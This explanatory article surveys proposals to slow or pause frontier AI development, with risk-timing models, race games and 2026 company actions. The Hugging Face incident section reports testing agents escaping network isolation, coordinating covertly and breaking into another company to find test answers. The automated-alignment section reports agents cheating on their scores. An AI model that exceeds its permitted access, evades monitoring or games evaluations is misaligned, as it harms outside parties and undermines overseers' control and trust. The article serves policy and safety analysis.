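# Coordinated slowdowns and pauses in frontier AI development

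## What a slowdown, a pause and a ban would each restrict

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a few companies build such models, including Anthropic (the developer of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and xAI. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and campaigners have asked these companies to limit development, or asked governments to make them, arguing that the models' abilities are growing faster than anyone's knowledge of how to control them. The proposals range from adding a few weeks between one model and the next to permanently outlawing a whole class of AI. A restriction is coordinated when competing developers accept it, or have to accept it, together.

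In 2026 the heads of AI companies began asking for a slowdown too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw little sense in one when others proposed it in 2023, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. By September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on safety could keep up, as he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Much of that work is alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers intend. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. President Trump rejected the idea, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his refusal to a fear of losing ground to China.

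### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. The developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network, which acquires its general abilities by learning to predict that data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. A rule restricting pretraining applies before anyone knows what the finished model can do, so it has to be based on something known in advance, such as the amount of computing power the developer plans to use. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Smaller research runs continued, and according to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged that they would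 make up part of the lost time.

In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of a model's skill at long practical jobs such as programming comes from this stage. So does some unwanted behaviour, notably reward hacking, in which a model scores well by a route the developer did not intend. Reinforcement learning can start from an existing model, so a rule against new pretraining runs would still let a developer keep improving the models it has. A restriction can also apply to reinforcement learning directly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists a delay to the company's frontier reinforcement-learning runs among its responses to a security failure that July.

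Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff, which begins once the model works and often well before the public has access. Three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 were still unreleased in early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff have the model write code and run experiments, and some of that work goes into building the next model. A restriction at this stage limits how the company may use a trained model but does not limit training. Lotz reports that Anthropic is trying out such a restriction on itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

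Release is the last stage, when customers get access through a product or when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Publishing the weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei notes that Anthropic had long supported risk-assessment requirements for commercially released models. The law he outlines would also require companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. A law that covered only release would allow a developer to train a dangerous model and use it internally to make a more capable one.

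### Slowdown, pause and ban

A slowdown, which Amodei calls pacing, deliberately reduces the rate at which frontier capability advances. The best-known example is Amodei's September proposal, in which he said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Because a slowdown restricts a rate, somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable and find a way to measure it, and both are hard when most of the progress happens inside private companies.

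A pause is a halt to training more capable frontier models, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter in which it asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Existing models would have stayed in use, and researchers could have kept studying them. If a pause depends on a condition, someone has to decide whether it has been met, and the harder the condition is to satisfy, the more the pause resembles a ban.

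In June 2026, Anthropic said in a post quoted by Scientific American that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The statements are compatible, since a person can want the option to pause without wanting to use it, but anyone who cites Anthropic as a supporter of a pause is relying only on the June statement.

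A ban prohibits AI above a stated level, with no planned end or with a very demanding condition for lifting it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar describes the target as AI too powerful for humans to control. A pause would stop a developer from training its next model today, even if that model fell below the level a ban prohibits. A ban becomes the tighter restriction only as models approach that level. Defining the level is difficult, and so is telling before a training run whether the resulting model will exceed it.

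Press reports use these words loosely. UA.News calls Anthropic's delay of a training run a six-week pause, which is accurate for that run. For the company as a whole, the delay was closer to a slowdown, because smaller research continued and Anthropic planned to begin the larger run in January if its security work had gone well enough.

### One company, one country, several countries

Each kind of restriction can apply to a single company, every company in a country, or companies in several countries. Nearly all the steps taken in 2026 were by single companies, because a company acting alone needs nobody else's agreement. Examples include Anthropic's delay, its 14-day wait, and its promise to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access close to an employee's.

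Binding every company in a country takes either an agreement among them or a law. In the United States, competitors who jointly slow their product development may be breaking antitrust law, the law firm Holland & Knight warns. Hassabis has proposed an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. A law can also bind companies that would never volunteer.

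An international arrangement adds the problem of checking on foreign laboratories. Fudan University summarises a proposal in which frontier laboratories in several countries would suspend work at the same time, subject to effective verification. The middle step of Amodei's scheme would cover companies in democratic countries, including those outside the United States, but not companies in China. Only the last step would bring in authoritarian governments.

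People who argue about "a pause" often have different participants in mind. Amodei objects that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an objection to a pause by America or by Anthropic while China continues. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. The request is fair, because the worry about China counts against a pause that leaves China out but has much less force against one that includes it, unless China could cheat. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would apply no matter who paused.

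### Models that help build their successors

Amodei said he changed his mind in 2026 because AI models were playing a growing part in building the next generation, and because of the July security failure at OpenAI.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which can then help build their own successors. In the full form, no human takes part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June post, uses the term only for the full form, and states that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry. The two statements are closer than they sound, because Amodei was using the term for the partial form, in which people still direct the work. Even the partial form matters to the case for slowing down, because if each model shortens the work on the next, people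 have less time to test one generation before another arrives.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a broader measure, the share of AI research and development that the company says Claude leads. Claude is strongest when somebody else has set the goal. In a standing test of how much a model can speed up a piece of training code, one version reached about 52 times the original speed, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Anthropic says large gaps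 remain when Claude has to choose the goals. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its aim of having an AI researcher by March 2028.

The companies report these numbers themselves and decide what to count. The one partial check comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic at the company's invitation. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, which staff were using mainly as an assistant. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Productivity and model progress are different quantities, but the gap between 12 and 1.9 is a good reason not to treat staff's self-reported productivity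 as a rate of progress.

The check has limits. METR relied on Anthropic's internal data and on Anthropic's own version of a public benchmark index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but without those details outsiders can't measure what a slowdown would have to limit.

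### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models ran as agents, taking many steps on a computer without a person directing each one, and had weaker safeguards than the public versions. They were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with agents on other tasks, but they got around both limits. They set up a makeshift message board inside OpenAI's systems, where they shared discoveries and divided up work. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to Holland & Knight, there were about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, and hundreds of the agents joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its own agents the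 next day. OpenAI says the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that its own customer data was unaffected.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The first message-board entry dates from May, during a training run, and the break-in took place during internal testing, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails the company uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe, which implies that the internal work had less protection. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what went wrong in training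 during May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, though he attached no probability to this. The argument for slowing down depends only on the weaker claim that capabilities are rising faster than the means of containing them. The incident is decent evidence for that claim, at least at one company.

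### Who bears the cost of caution

The people who run these companies widely share the case for caution, but Lotz writes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. A developer that waits while its rivals carry on can lose customers and its place at the frontier, and the world may gain little safety if the rivals build the same thing a few months later. The unilateral cost is what a cautious developer or country loses in this way.

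A rule that binds all competing developers at the same time could remove much of that loss, because no developer could get ahead of the others by ignoring it. Everyone would still wait longer for any benefits of the next models, and a national rule could put careful countries at a disadvantage instead of careful companies. The choice between a slowdown, a pause and a ban is therefore also a question of who bears the burden of caution and whether a rule can spread it.

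## What extra time would buy and what waiting would cost

Amodei judges any slowdown by asking "what would you do with the extra time". In 2023 he saw no good answer, because he thought looking for alignment problems in that year's models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 go wrong in ways worth studying. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of a serious failure if developers spend the time on alignment. He does not estimate how large the reduction would be. The public would also have longer to debate how to use the technology.

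He dismisses the earlier years too quickly. Part of what failed in the Hugging Face incident was ordinary computer security, and developers could have practised keeping agents off the internet while the agents were still harmless. Outside evaluators could have learned how to work inside a company. But none of this required a pause, and a laboratory that neglected it at full speed might also have neglected it during a pause. The value of six months in 2023 depends on how far lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones, and the value of a slowdown today is uncertain for the same reason.

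### A model of risk during takeoff

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that makes this dependence explicit. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a developer through a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 between those points. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet:

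hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

h(F) is the risk of having a model of capability F, which builds up each month the model is in use. k(F) is the risk of advancing, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It is multiplied by dF/dt, the speed at which capability grows, so a given gain in capability adds the same total amount of this risk whether it takes a month or a year. S is the stock of safety knowledge. As S grows, the factor e^(−S) shrinks both risks, so adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

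Slowing down therefore does not improve safety by itself, because the developer still takes every risky step and the world spends more months exposed to existing models. Any safety benefit must come through S or through changes in how long the developer spends at each level. In one of Gan's examples, a rule cuts the share of computing power going to capability research from 50% to 7.7%. If safety research produced no knowledge, that rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

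Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%, and one of 1.39 means 75%.

In Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, capability grows at the rate φ(F) · (xK)^ε, where K is the developer's total computing power, x is the share it gives to capability research, and φ(F) rises with F because better models speed up research. Gan sets ε at one half, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed. Gan calculates that halving the research share from 50% to 25% would stretch an 18-month takeoff to only 22.1 months, because the slower developer reaches each stage with more chips.

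Safety knowledge grows at the rate σ · y(s), where σ is the yield of a month's research at the usual effort and y(s) depends on s, the share of computing power that goes to safety research. Returns diminish here too, and raising that share from 5% to 100% makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast.

Gan bases the numbers in the equations on three judgments from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for regulating American developers, and on his own assumptions.

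| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability if government caps each company's assessed risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Division of the hazard | Half from having models, half from advancing | Gan's assumption |
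| Timing of the hazard | Three quarters in the last 3 months or so | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of safety knowledge | 0.086 a month | Gan's fit to the 40% figure |

Gan uses the 75% as an input to a scenario, not as his estimate of the danger, and he points out that other people's figures are lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5% to 10%.

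The figure for safety knowledge needs the same caution. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would produce the 40% outcome, then solved for the rate of learning that would make this true. The pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40% in the model because he built it that way. The model can show how the result changes under different assumptions.

### A twelve-month pause, worked through

The following numbers are illustrative and are not Gan's. Suppose a developer stops for 12 months while its existing models carry a hazard of 1% a month. Development after the pause would carry a cumulative hazard of 1.0, equivalent to a 63% probability of catastrophe, and it follows the same course as it would have without the pause. If safety knowledge grows by m a month, the pause has two effects:

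hazard added while waiting = 0.01 × (1 − e^(−12m)) / m

later hazard removed = 1.0 × (1 − e^(−12m))

With m at 0.086, the year of waiting adds about 0.075 to the total hazard. This is less than the 0.12 that a constant 1% a month would add, because the existing models become safer as knowledge grows. The new knowledge also lowers the later hazard by about 0.64, so the total falls from 1.0 to about 0.43 and the probability of catastrophe falls from 63% to 35%.

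If safety research is instead a tenth as productive, so that m is 0.0086, waiting adds about 0.114 and removes about 0.098, and the pause slightly raises the total, to 1.016. In this example, the pause breaks even when m is 0.01. More generally, pausing reduces risk only if m multiplied by the hazard still ahead exceeds the monthly hazard of waiting. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units, so nobody knows which of the two cases is closer to reality.

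The rule favors early pauses. At the start of Gan's scenario, the hazard of waiting is only 0.00235 a month, while the total hazard still to come is 1.386, so a pause would reduce risk even if safety research were about 2% as productive as he assumes. A lower overall risk would not change that, since both hazards would shrink together. But after month 15.9 of the 18, the current model is so dangerous, and so little hazard remains to prevent, that waiting at the usual level of safety research adds risk. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that most of the danger still lies ahead. Someone who thinks existing models are already very dangerous has less reason to think that freezing development while leaving those models in use would improve safety.

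### Waiting for better models to study

The bacteria comparison can also be used to argue against a slowdown in 2026. If the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them, today's models may look just as primitive by 2028, in which case it would be better to continue development now and stop later.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates the safety work people can do before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) from the work they can do once they have it. He expects moderate progress beforehand, when people can study only AGI's precursors. Once they have the real system but before it is in general use, he expects weeks to months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate, and very slow progress after that.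 For many of the settings he tries, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it. For some of them, it is better to accelerate development now to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

The burst is a plausible assumption, since researchers could test the actual system and use its help, but no one has observed such a burst.

Gan examines the same objection by asking when a single 12-month pause would help most if the freed computing power went to safety research. Under his basic assumptions, the pause works best at the very start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. This cut is larger than in the fitted example because more computing power goes into safety. The start is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period. If half of all safety knowledge loses its relevance along the way, the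 best date moves to month 2, but the gain over pausing immediately is almost nothing. A much later pause is best only if both things happen. It then begins at month 9.2 and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

So a developer that stops too early gives up three percentage points in the case most favourable to waiting. One that stops too late could lose far more, because three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. Bostrom's plan also requires people to hold back when they possess a working AGI and have the most to gain from using it. He thinks company leaders or governments may have more choice over that pause than over the earlier pace of development, which competition largely determines. He may be right, but it is a gamble to race to the most dangerous point and rely on the people in charge to hold back there.

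### Computing power that piles up

Chip factories keep producing while training is halted. In Gan's scenario, a developer that stops for a year restarts with four times the computing power and can do research twice as fast as before the pause. The unused capacity is known as an overhang. Under his formula for the rebound, a year's pause at the start delays the end of takeoff by only about five months, from month 18 to month 23. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project worries that chips left idle under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

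The rebound does not necessarily raise the risk. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, although nobody learns anything about safety during it. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201 because the developer spends less time with each dangerous model before moving to a more capable one. Pauses that begin after month 12.8 raise the probability instead.

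This result is fragile because it holds only if a leap in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. That is hard to believe when people need time to run tests and react to what they find. If faster leaps are more dangerous, the rebound can add risk, as Gan acknowledges.

Controlling the restart is a better answer. Because computing power quadruples in a year, an eighth of it after a one-year pause can do the work that half of it did before. A rule limiting capability research to that eighth would reproduce the original rate of progress one year late and leave the rest for safety research and customers. But the rule would have to stay in force after the pause, just when the developer most wants to catch up. Growth in computing power also lets a foreign rival restart in secret more quickly, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyses the difficulty this creates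 for treaties.

The model also assumes that computing power grows on schedule regardless of the rules. If investors expected a long pause, they might buy fewer chips, which would weaken the rebound, though they might keep buying if they expected a short one.

### AI that does the safety research

If AI can speed up its own development, it may also be able to speed up alignment research, and the gap that a slowdown is meant to close might close without one. Researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of California, Berkeley, tested part of this idea in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, reward hacking, sycophancy (going along with a user's false beliefs) and giving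 in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers).

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the research literature, choose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, and train the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome and posted the result for the other agents to build on. The score covered three to five public benchmarks for each fault and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed. Agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it noticeably damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden to check whether the improvements were real.

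The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the retrained models behaved better in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke misconduct.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 that the researchers received.

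The comparison makes the agents look better than they are, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. An agent team's winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as a case for dividing the work between people and agents.

A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to what a company would need if each model helped to build the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the corrected model scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 spent those hours optimising the model's score on that audit, so the 65% may overstate how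 well the model would behave elsewhere.

Monitoring caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it either built training data that imitated the test or disguised a forbidden step. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is little reassurance about agents that try harder to hide their cheating.

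A slowdown may still be necessary despite these results. Every fault in the study already had benchmarks, and half an hour of training was enough to see whether a method worked. Failures that appear only over days of independent work take much longer to observe, and Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. The Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of agents cooperated over several days, was one such failure. Better tools for safety research also make each month of delay more productive. In Gan's equations, this means a larger m and a stronger case for at least a short wait.

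The study also bears on the argument about 2023, because work from that "bacteria" period was still useful three years later, at least for small models. Nearly all the methods that agents tried against sycophancy built on a technique published in 2023. In a single trial without the initial literature review, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%.

### Lives lost to delay

Even a successful delay has a price. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He begins with a choice between launching it now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of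 about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises average life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The cutoff is very sensitive to the prize. If success added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would put it at 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend running a 97% risk. The formula counts average years of life and leaves out the option of waiting for a safer launch. If waiting is possible, the choice depends on whether the reduction in risk outweighs the deaths that would occur in the meantime. He assumes that about one person in 40 dies each year. If the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, waiting another year is worthwhile when it lowers that chance by about two percentage points.

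Bostrom finds that the best delay is a single-digit number of years over a wide range of assumptions. It is longer when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow. An early launch is better if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In his basic model, caring less about the distant future lengthens the best delay, as does being reluctant to gamble the life one has. Expecting a much better life after the launch shortens it. People who are old or seriously ill have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and well. If developers can test the system, he favours letting the launch date depend on the results.

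Gan's and Bostrom's assumptions can be combined. If the risk at full speed is 5%, and a year's pause shrinks the cumulative hazard in the same proportion as in Gan's scenario, the risk falls by about 3.1 points, to 1.9%. That narrowly justifies the pause, since on Bostrom's assumptions a year's delay must lower the risk by at least 2.3 points to be worthwhile. If safety research is a tenth as productive, the risk falls by less than half a point and the delay loses more years of life than it saves. At low levels of risk, the case for waiting depends almost entirely on how productive safety research is.

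All of this counts only people already alive. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that anyone deciding what is best overall would need to consider it. The omission matters because, for someone who gives weight to future generations, extinction would be a vastly greater loss than the deaths of everyone now living. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified on that view. Even so, Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks.

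Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, classes Bostrom's paper as accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's willingness to hurry towards AGI better than it fits the wait he recommends once AGI arrives. His argument is strong against a permanent ban, which would give up the medical benefits for everyone now alive, but much weaker against a delay of a year or two. The figure of 62 million deaths a year is also an upper limit on the deaths that each year of delay would cause, because new treatments need trials and time to reach people, as Bostrom accepts when discussing AI just short of AGI.

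### Growth and gradual adoption

A slowdown also holds back ordinary uses of AI. Gan estimates what customers would lose if a developer gave all its computing power to safety research for seven and a half months, then resumed its original course with a larger share for safety than before. They would lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years, and 4.1% over five years. In his scenario the plan lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, so the loss looks small if one believes the scenario. But a government facing an election within two years would see mostly the loss.

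The economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how long a society should run an AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI adds 8% a year to incomes and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and being alive at today's income is worth five times a year's consumption. Society should stop running the AI when another year of growth is worth less than 1% of everything put at risk.

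In Jones's model, if every doubling of income is equally valuable, society should stop after about 37 years, with a 31% chance of extinction along the way. If the value of extra income fades faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2), it should stop after about five years, at a cumulative risk of 5%, because rich people have more to lose and less to gain from another increase in income. Jones also finds that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI lengthens lives as well as raising incomes, since extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. The case for accepting more risk therefore depends partly on how likely Bostrom's hoped-for medical advances are.

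In Jones's problem the yearly risk is constant, so nobody gains by waiting to learn more. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman focus on learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), which studies how fast to adopt a technology while society is still finding out about its harms. They favour gradual adoption that speeds up as experience accumulates without a disaster. If the damage from a disaster would grow with the technology's productivity, a more productive technology calls for slower adoption, because more would depend on it by the time it failed.

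Their reasoning applies better to releasing AI into hospitals, banks and power grids than to training frontier models. A government can let hospitals start using a model one by one and watch what happens. But this teaches it nothing about a model that a developer is still training or using only internally, and the Hugging Face incident began with such a model.

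## Why a company that slows down alone pays for it

When one company slows down, its rivals also benefit from any added safety, but only the company that slowed down loses customers. A two-company game with invented numbers shows how this can push both to race even if each understands the danger.

### A game with two companies

Two companies compete for a market worth 100. If they develop at the same speed they split it 50/50, and if one is faster they split it 80/20. A catastrophe costs each company 200, no matter who caused it. Its probability is 2% if both are careful, 11% if one goes fast and 20% if both do. A company's payoff is its part of the market minus its expected loss from a catastrophe:

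| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 − 4 = 46 | 20 − 22 = −2 |
| Company goes fast | 80 − 22 = 58 | 50 − 40 = 10 |

A company gets 12 more by going fast than by being careful, whether its rival is careful (58 instead of 46) or fast (10 instead of −2), so neither company needs to guess what the other will do. Both go fast and get 10 each, when they could have had 46 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

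A company that speeds up takes 30 in sales from its rival but adds nine percentage points to the risk, which costs it 18. The rival loses 48, the 30 in sales plus another 18 from the added risk, and the faster company has no commercial reason to care about the rival's loss.

Suppose a regulator fines any company that goes fast an amount F and catches offenders with probability q. The expected fine is qF, so once qF exceeds 12, careful development is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches half of offenders, F has to exceed 24. If it catches one in ten, F has to exceed 120, which is more than the whole market is worth, and a company might go bankrupt before paying it. If the expected fine is large enough, both companies are careful, neither pays a fine, and each earns 46. So a company can sensibly refuse to slow down alone while asking for a law that would punish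 it for going fast.

The dilemma would disappear if each company lost more than about 333 in a catastrophe, because the extra risk would then outweigh the extra sales and both would be careful without any law. It would also disappear if the faster company could win only 67 of the market instead of 80. Much of the disagreement about whether AI companies need a common rule is about how much of a catastrophe's harm would fall on a company itself and how much a lead is worth.

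### Close races and bitter rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

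If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin d, the second team can overtake by setting its safety level just below s − d, where s is the leader's safety level. Overtaking gives it a payoff of about s − d, while staying behind gives it (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It will stay behind only if s is no greater than d/e, so d/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead lowers that probability to 40%.

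Extra teams matter because they tend to narrow the lead. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random from the same range, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, which counts against the hope that openness will calm the race. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, announces that the company has released figures on its models' perplexity over time, despite their competitive sensitivity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI hopes it can become part of a shared measure of progress. Without an agreed limit, rivals could simply use such figures to judge how close the race is.

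Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a more encouraging conclusion about openness in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In Gan's summary, the two firms they study find it harder to keep to a slow pace if they can hide their capabilities. The two results are probably compatible. Knowing how advanced a rival is helps a company race against it, but it also helps the company check whether the rival is keeping a promise to slow down, which matters only if the rival has made one.

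### When haste is worth the risk

In the two-company game, caution is better for both companies. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, examine when this is true. In their model, developers must complete a certain number of steps to win a large prize, and they earn smaller amounts along the way. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move at a higher speed, v, but a developer that always skips them has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. An unsafe developer also risks being caught at each step, and it earns nothing for a step in which it is caught.

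Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start safely and then repeat their rival's last move. If the prize is large and close, two thresholds determine what happens.

The developers do better as a group when all of them are safe if

p > 1 − 1/v

because haste brings the prize v times as quickly, but an unsafe developer keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Safe behaviour spreads through the population only if

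p > 1 − 1/(3v)

This second threshold is higher because an unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, developers are careful out of self-interest when the risk of a setback is above 78%, and a rule changes little. Between 33% and 78%, they race even though they would all be better off if nobody did, so regulation helps. Below 33%, racing earns them more on average than caution, so a rule against it suppresses useful innovation. In a very long race, the final prize matters less than the earnings along the way. Safe strategies then do well even at a 60% risk, and in some cases developers would be better off being less cautious.

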